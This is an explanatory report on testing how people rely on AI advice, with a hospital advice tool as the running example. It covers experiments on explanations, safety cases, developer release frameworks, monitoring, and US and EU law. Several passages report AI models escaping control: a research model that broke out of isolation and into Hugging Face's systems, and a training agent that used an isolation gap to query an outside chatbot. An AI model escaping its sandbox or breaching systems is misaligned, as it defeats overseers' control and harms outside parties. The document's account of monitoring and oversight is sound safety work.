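| Shown with the model's answer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
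| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the model's explanations made better use of its right advice and corrected more of its wrong advice. They were the only group to score above the model's own 60%. The gain in accuracy looks solid for such a small experiment. The gain in corrections is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both gains, and one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

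The difference probably arises because a reader can check a logical argument line by line against the question. A paragraph about the shapes in a pattern is much harder to check, and a reader cannot find a fact in the reasoning if the model never had it. However, the visual explanations came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the task may not be the only cause.

An experiment with actual reasoning traces gives this explanation some support. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong by design, and each condition had 25 people. Traces and summaries helped most when people were familiar with a problem. When people doubted that they could solve it, a text arguing both for and against the answer helped most.

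Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures for accuracy and for right answers accepted are enough to work out how many wrong answers people accepted, and the result is kinder to traces:

| Shown with R1's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
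| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Compared with no explanation, the trace mostly reduced underreliance and hardly changed overreliance. People were as accurate with the trace as with the arguments for and against, but with the trace they accepted more wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. The arguments for and against are therefore the better choice where a wrong answer does serious damage. But each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points mean little.

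Readers also notice some faults more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one piece of reasoning each, about a moral question accompanied by a picture. Readers reported an error in 69% of the texts that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound texts. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors, although it didn't increase their stated trust. Readers' difficulty in noticing missing steps is worrying for medical advice, where most severe errors are omissions.

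Showing people more of a model's output can make them perform worse when the model is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's evidence, reasoning and judgements did significantly worse than unaided raters in such cases, while raters who saw only its overall judgement did not.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers should stop offering reasoning to users as an explanation. They say that it encourages people to defer to the model because it resembles an expert thinking aloud, and that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The second point, about faithfulness, matters less here than it seems to, because a reader can use an unfaithful argument to check an answer if the argument itself is checkable, as the logic questions show. The first point has better support, but the evidence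 is too mixed to justify a general ban, so a deployer has to test the product both with the reasoning visible and with it hidden.

Another option is to show people the documents behind the advice, as Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants checked factual claims and rated these documents as more useful than the model's explanations, whether or not the model was right. The treasurer would then see the bank statement and the grant letter beside the recommendation.

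### A protocol for testing the pair

The evaluator needs results on the same cases for the person alone, the model alone and the two together. Comparing the joint result with the person's shows whether the model helps, and comparing it with the model's shows whether the person adds anything. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used an efficient design in which each physician managed four to six cases and saw advice on all but one randomly chosen case. The participants should be the people who will use the product, since a trial with accountants would be weak evidence of how a volunteer treasurer would perform.

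Measuring overreliance requires cases where the model's advice is wrong, and a random sample may not contain enough of them. Suppose 30 treasurers each decide 20 cases. If the model is wrong in 5% of the cases, only 30 of the 600 decisions involve wrong advice, and a measured overreliance of 40% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. If it is wrong in a quarter of them, 150 decisions do, and the margin falls to about 8 points. The real margins would be wider, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. The evaluator should use mistakes the model has really made, including omissions, rather than invent them. Too many mistakes will make people suspicious, so it is worth running a second group with a realistic error rate.

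In other cases, the person should know something relevant that the model doesn't. The evaluator could tell one group of treasurers, but not the model, that a large grant ends next month, and have another group decide the same cases without that information. If the treasurers who know the grant is ending still accept a loan that depends on it, the advice is leading them to disregard what they know. Running these cases with the model's reasoning visible and hidden would show whether seeing the reasoning contributes to this.

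Participants should record their own judgement before they see the model's advice. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether the model caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a customised GPT-4 in which 43 of the 70 clinicians answered before consulting the model and the other 27 saw its analysis first. After the 43 consulted the model, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and an average would have hidden the falls.

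The model shouldn't see that first judgement unless it would in the real product, because it may copy the judgement, which would make its second opinion much less useful. In a sample from the same trial, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered independently, and in 48% when the clinician had entered them first. Recording a judgement may also make people think harder than they would at work. If the product won't require this step, some participants should skip it so that the evaluator can see how much it changes people's decisions.

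When the advice is a plan, the person may have no single answer to accept or reject. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) instead defines overreliance as missing errors in a faulty output, and underreliance as correcting or doubting a sound one. The treasurer could review ten recovery plans, some with a step that can't work, and mark whatever needs changing.

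The results have to be adjusted to the error rate expected in use. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *u* the rate of underreliance and *c* the share of wrong advice that the person replaces with the right answer. Then

$$\text{accuracy of the pair}=a(1-u)+(1-a)c$$

and the pair is more accurate than the model alone only if $(1-a)c$ is greater than $au$. In the logic experiment, people who read the model's explanations had a *u* of 10.8% and a *c* of 47.5%. At those rates, a person improves on any model that is right less than about 81% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the pair would score only 87%, because people would reject far more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

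Keeping the person may still do less harm, even if the pair is less accurate than the model alone. Suppose turning down a right answer counts as 1 unit of harm, and acting on a wrong answer or failing to correct it counts as 10. In 100 cases, the model alone would make 5 mistakes, for 50 units of harm. The pair would turn down about 10 right answers and leave between 2 and 3 wrong ones uncorrected, for a total of about 37. But both of the pair's error rates come from an experiment in which the model was wrong four times in ten. People who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, so the evaluator would have to measure both rates again with the better model.

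## Setting conditions for deployment and watching the system in use

After testing the model and the people who will use it, somebody has to decide whether to deploy, restrict or reject the system. They should set the rule for that decision before seeing any results, because people who want a product can usually find a reason to accept it afterwards.

Suppose a hospital wants an advice tool for its general wards and will accept severe errors reaching patients in at most 0.5% of cases. Its doctors decide 600 test cases with the tool's help. If no severe error gets past them, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.5% and the tool passes. A single severe error raises the bound to about 0.8%, and the hospital would then need about 950 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring the bound back to 0.5%. A tool with a true rate of 0.3% is within the limit but has only about one chance in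 six of getting through 600 cases without a severe error, so failing this test can mean only that the hospital has too little evidence.

Restricting the tool makes sense when its errors cluster in one group of patients. Suppose six severe errors get through in 900 cases, and five of them are among the 150 patients with kidney failure. The other 750 patients had one, a rate of 0.13% with an upper bound of 0.63%, which is still above the limit. The evaluator also chose this restriction after seeing where the errors fell, so the restricted tool needs to be tested on a fresh set of cases. The restriction works only if the software can recognise kidney failure from the record and withhold its advice. If the errors are scattered across patients, there is no group to exclude, and the hospital should refuse the tool or wait for a better one.

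### A safety case for the hospital tool

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the three kinds of argument that developers of advanced AI usually make, which are that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The hospital has to rely mostly on safeguards, because its tool can plainly give bad advice and a model can be wrong without attempting any harm.

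The main claim should name the use, which the evaluation specification already describes. For this tool, it could be: "When doctors on the general wards use this version for decisions that can wait at least an hour, severe errors reach patients in at most 0.5% of cases, and less often than when the same doctors work without it." That claim depends on five smaller ones:

| Supporting claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
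|---|---|---|
| The tool seldom gives severely wrong advice | Specialists' marks on cases from the hospital's own records, with omissions counted | Severe errors above the agreed rate in any large group of patients |
| Doctors catch most of the severe errors it does make | A trial with the ward's own doctors and mistakes the tool has really made | Doctors with the tool let through more severe errors than doctors without it |
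| Its behaviour in tests carries over to the wards | A silent trial, in which the tool advises on real patients but nobody sees the advice | A clearly higher error rate than in the tests |
| Staff use it only as intended | Access controls and a count of requests by ward and type | Regular use in the emergency department |
| The hospital would notice if it got worse | A calculation of how long a given rise in errors would take to show up | A doubling of severe errors could go unnoticed for a year |

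The last column is the most useful because it commits the hospital in advance to which results would change its decision. Someone other than the person proposing the tool should try to produce those results. Strong evidence in one row can't make up for missing evidence in another. If emergency department doctors began using the tool with only two minutes to decide, for example, high ratings from specialists would not show that it was safe for them.

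Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. A safety case is easier to make for a hospital tool with one narrow use than for a general model, because the hospital can at least list the decisions its doctors make on a ward.

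### How developers decide to release a model

Developers run their own reviews before anyone else can buy the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. The fullest account from outside the company is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

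| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | Checks before entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring | None listed |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | The model's own training, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and of how easy it is to monitor |
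| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | The model's own training, classifiers and investigation afterwards | More safety tests and automated attacks, with outside testers for the most capable models |

OpenAI treats moving a model from research to staff use as a major change in risk, since the model's actions can then affect the company's own systems. One of the tests before this step replays records of real programming work to see how the new model behaves. OpenAI then considers alerts from the staff stage when deciding on public release. A hospital could follow the same order by starting with a silent trial, then opening the tool to one ward before the rest.

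OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July 2026, when a research model got out of its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra's test result made it the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating that required stronger safeguards. A model with this rating can, given the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that in November the company began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards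 and monitoring from inside the company.

Google and Anthropic have comparable policies. The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of the safety case before a public launch once a model reaches a critical capability level. Under the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

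It is doubtful that these policies bind developers much. Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth can't fully explain the low scores. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and phrases such as "may consider" left companies to decide whether to take important actions, including pausing development. The scores cover written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does, and they predate the 2026 documents. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) still found that capabilities had advanced faster than several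 of the practices used to manage risk.

The larger problem for the hospital is that these frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model could pass all of those reviews and still leave out the test that a patient needs, so the developer's approval to release it can't replace any row of the hospital's safety case.

### Changes that call for new tests

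A deployer should retest when the supplier replaces the model, but changes to the surrounding system can matter as much. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding can require new safeguards even when the model stays the same.

| Change | Why the old results may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Larger token budget | The model can complete longer tasks, including harmful ones, and may revise a good answer into a bad one | Harmful requests and quality of advice, at the new budget |
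| New tools | Outside text can influence the advice, and a mistake can become an action | Forbidden actions, along with permitted tasks that need the same tools |
| Longer autonomy | More steps go by before anybody looks | Complete tasks of the new length, judged by their outcome |
| New users | They ask different questions and catch a different share of the errors | The trial of people and model together |

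Giving an agent more autonomy raises the chance that it will make a serious mistake before a person next checks its work. If it makes a serious mistake on one step in 1,000, that chance is 0.5% when a person checks every 5 steps and 4.9% when they check every 50.

Some developers already accept a duty of this kind. The European part of OpenAI's legal compliance framework requires the company to revise its safety report when further training changes a model's capabilities or when new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The company also reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. A hospital could write the same triggers into its contract and require the supplier to announce in advance any change to the model, its standing instructions or its token limits.

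### What to log and what to watch

For each recommendation, the hospital should record the model version, its settings and instructions, the information it received, the documents it retrieved, its advice, the doctor's final decision and, later, what happened to the patient. Without the settings, nobody can rerun a case that went wrong. These logs contain medical records, so they need the same protection as the rest of a patient's file.

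The override rate, the share of recommendations that doctors reject or change, is the easiest signal to collect and the easiest to misread. Imagine that doctors receive 10,000 recommendations in March and override 800, and that in April they override only 400. The tool may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking. To find out which, specialists can review a random sample of overridden recommendations and another of accepted ones. In this invented example, 60% of the overrides correct a real error in both months:

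| | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Share of errors caught | Errors expected in a sample of 200 accepted recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 480 | 184 | 72% | 4 |
| April, if doctors check less | 240 | 424 | 36% | 9 |
| April, if the tool has improved | 240 | 60 | 80% | 1 |

The override rate is 4% in both versions of April, so a hospital that reviews only the disagreements will not see the difference between them. The difference appears only in a sample of accepted recommendations.

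Patients' outcomes matter most, but they take time to appear and depend on many things besides the advice. Introducing the tool one ward at a time, in random order, lets the hospital compare outcomes in wards that have it with outcomes in wards that don't yet. Near misses, meaning wrong advice that somebody caught before it did harm, appear sooner. The number reported also depends on how willing staff are to report them, so a rise after a reminder to report doesn't necessarily mean the advice has got worse.

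Alarms based on rare events are slow to detect a real increase. Suppose that staff report an average of two severe near misses a month, and the hospital suspends the tool if they report six or more in a month. Chance alone would trigger a suspension about once every five years. But if the true rate doubled to four a month, the alarm would have only a 21% chance of going off in any given month, and would take almost five months on average to do so. The hospital could lower the threshold to five and accept more false alarms, or also monitor more common signals, such as moderate errors in the monthly sample.

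A problem can also continue long after it is noticed. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞, citing the company's account, reports that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job did not stop until 2.5 hours had passed. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone still has to give that order. A hospital should name the person on duty who can switch the tool off without asking permission, and make sure that the wards can work without it that day.

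### The law in the United States

American law turns on whether a doctor can check the advice. Under a statute of December 2016, decision software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heartbeat
- it works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines
- it supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations about it
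- it is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them

The FDA reissued its guidance on these criteria on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains how the agency reads the statute. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device. So does an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it supports a decision that can't wait. Software that directs the doctor to one specific answer fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

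Small changes can affect whether a product is regulated. A program that recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history may not face enforcement, but it becomes a regulated device if it also reads spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. New tools, new users and more urgent decisions are therefore reasons to check a system's legal status as well as its safety.

Covington points out that the FDA has never defined which decisions are time-critical. At a public briefing in March (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026), an official said that a program predicting harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail the urgency test, although the agency's own example of such a program does fail it.

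The ward tool could well be exempt if it works from notes and laboratory results, offers doctors a list of options and is not used in emergencies. In that case the FDA would not examine its evidence before the hospital bought it, and the hospital may be the only body that ever asks for a safety case. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the January changes allow more products onto the market without FDA review.

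Stricter or at least more specific rules may follow. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risk of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper does not yet create any duties.

### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, instead regulates oversight directly. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, which covers most software that advises on diagnosis or treatment. They also include AI for a list of uses such as emergency triage. The charity's tool for deciding about its own borrowing is probably outside both groups.

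Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the law's term for overreliance, particularly with systems that give recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system in use, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

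Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for medical devices. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A hospital should confirm the dates in the EU's Official Journal before planning around them, and a later deadline is no reason to delay measuring overreliance.

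### Whether a readable explanation makes review possible

Both sets of rules are based on the assumption that a person with the right information can check the advice. For software to meet the fourth American criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, what data was used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and point out any that are missing. The FDA accepts that a language model may qualify if it lets a professional adequately review the basis of its recommendations.

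It is hard to give doctors what they need to check an AI tool's recommendation. An account of the tool's training and test results helps a doctor judge it in general, but doesn't explain why it made this recommendation for this patient. The model's stated reasoning seems to explain that, but it may leave out what determined the answer. In some experiments, people who saw the reasoning followed the advice more often without catching more errors. Doctors may also fail to act because the software didn't prompt them to, which the FDA includes in its definition of automation bias. For example, a clear explanation of three recommended tests won't reveal a fourth that the tool should have included.

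Time also limits how much explanation a doctor can use. A doctor who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes for a 1,200-word explanation. On a round with three minutes for each patient, the doctor will not have time to finish it, even if it is clearly written. The FDA advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overload.

A hospital can test whether the tool's explanations help doctors review its advice. In its trial of doctors using the tool, it can show the explanations to only one of two groups and give both groups as much time as they would have on the ward. If the group with explanations catches 60% of the tool's errors and the other group catches 30%, the explanations make review possible. If the figures are 32% and 30%, the explanations hardly help, even if doctors find them clear. The hospital should also compare how much good advice each group rejects,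 because explanations that made doctors suspicious of all advice would also lead them to catch more errors.

American law doesn't require this test. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable. The FDA doesn't recommend a specific kind of usability testing to show that users really review the output, though it may ask for such evidence if it has doubts. The European duty comes closer because it names the bias, but people who are aware of a bias can still be influenced by it. The physicians in Pakistan had trained to question a model's output and still did worse with flawed advice than with correct advice.

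### The cost of waiting

Testing delays patients' access to tools that might help them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber supports sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output would do. The AMA, the largest American association of doctors, has also called for oversight in proportion to risk. Even so, the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

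The objection is right that delay can lead to deaths, and a rough calculation shows when this harm outweighs the benefit of testing. Suppose the hospital makes 10,000 relevant decisions a month, and doctors working without the tool make 80 severe errors. There is an 80% chance that the tool would prevent 30 of these errors a month and a 20% chance that it would add 30. The hospital expects to use the tool for two years.

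If the hospital tests for two months first, and the test always gives the right answer, it can expect to prevent 0.8 × 30 × 22 = 528 severe errors. If it deploys at once and withdraws a harmful tool after *d* months, it can expect to prevent

$$0.8\times30\times24-0.2\times30\times d=576-6d$$

Deploying immediately is better if the hospital would discover the harm in less than eight months. If the tool has a 50% chance of helping, the limit falls to two months. Real tests also sometimes give wrong results, which strengthens the case for deploying early.

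So the case for deploying early depends on good monitoring, but the alarm based on near misses needed almost five months to detect a doubling. A hospital with good reason to expect a benefit, and a way of noticing harm within weeks, can reasonably start on one ward while testing continues. A hospital that keeps no logs and doesn't review accepted advice might not discover the harm within two years. In that case, it would expect deploying at once to prevent only 432 severe errors, 96 fewer than waiting for the test.
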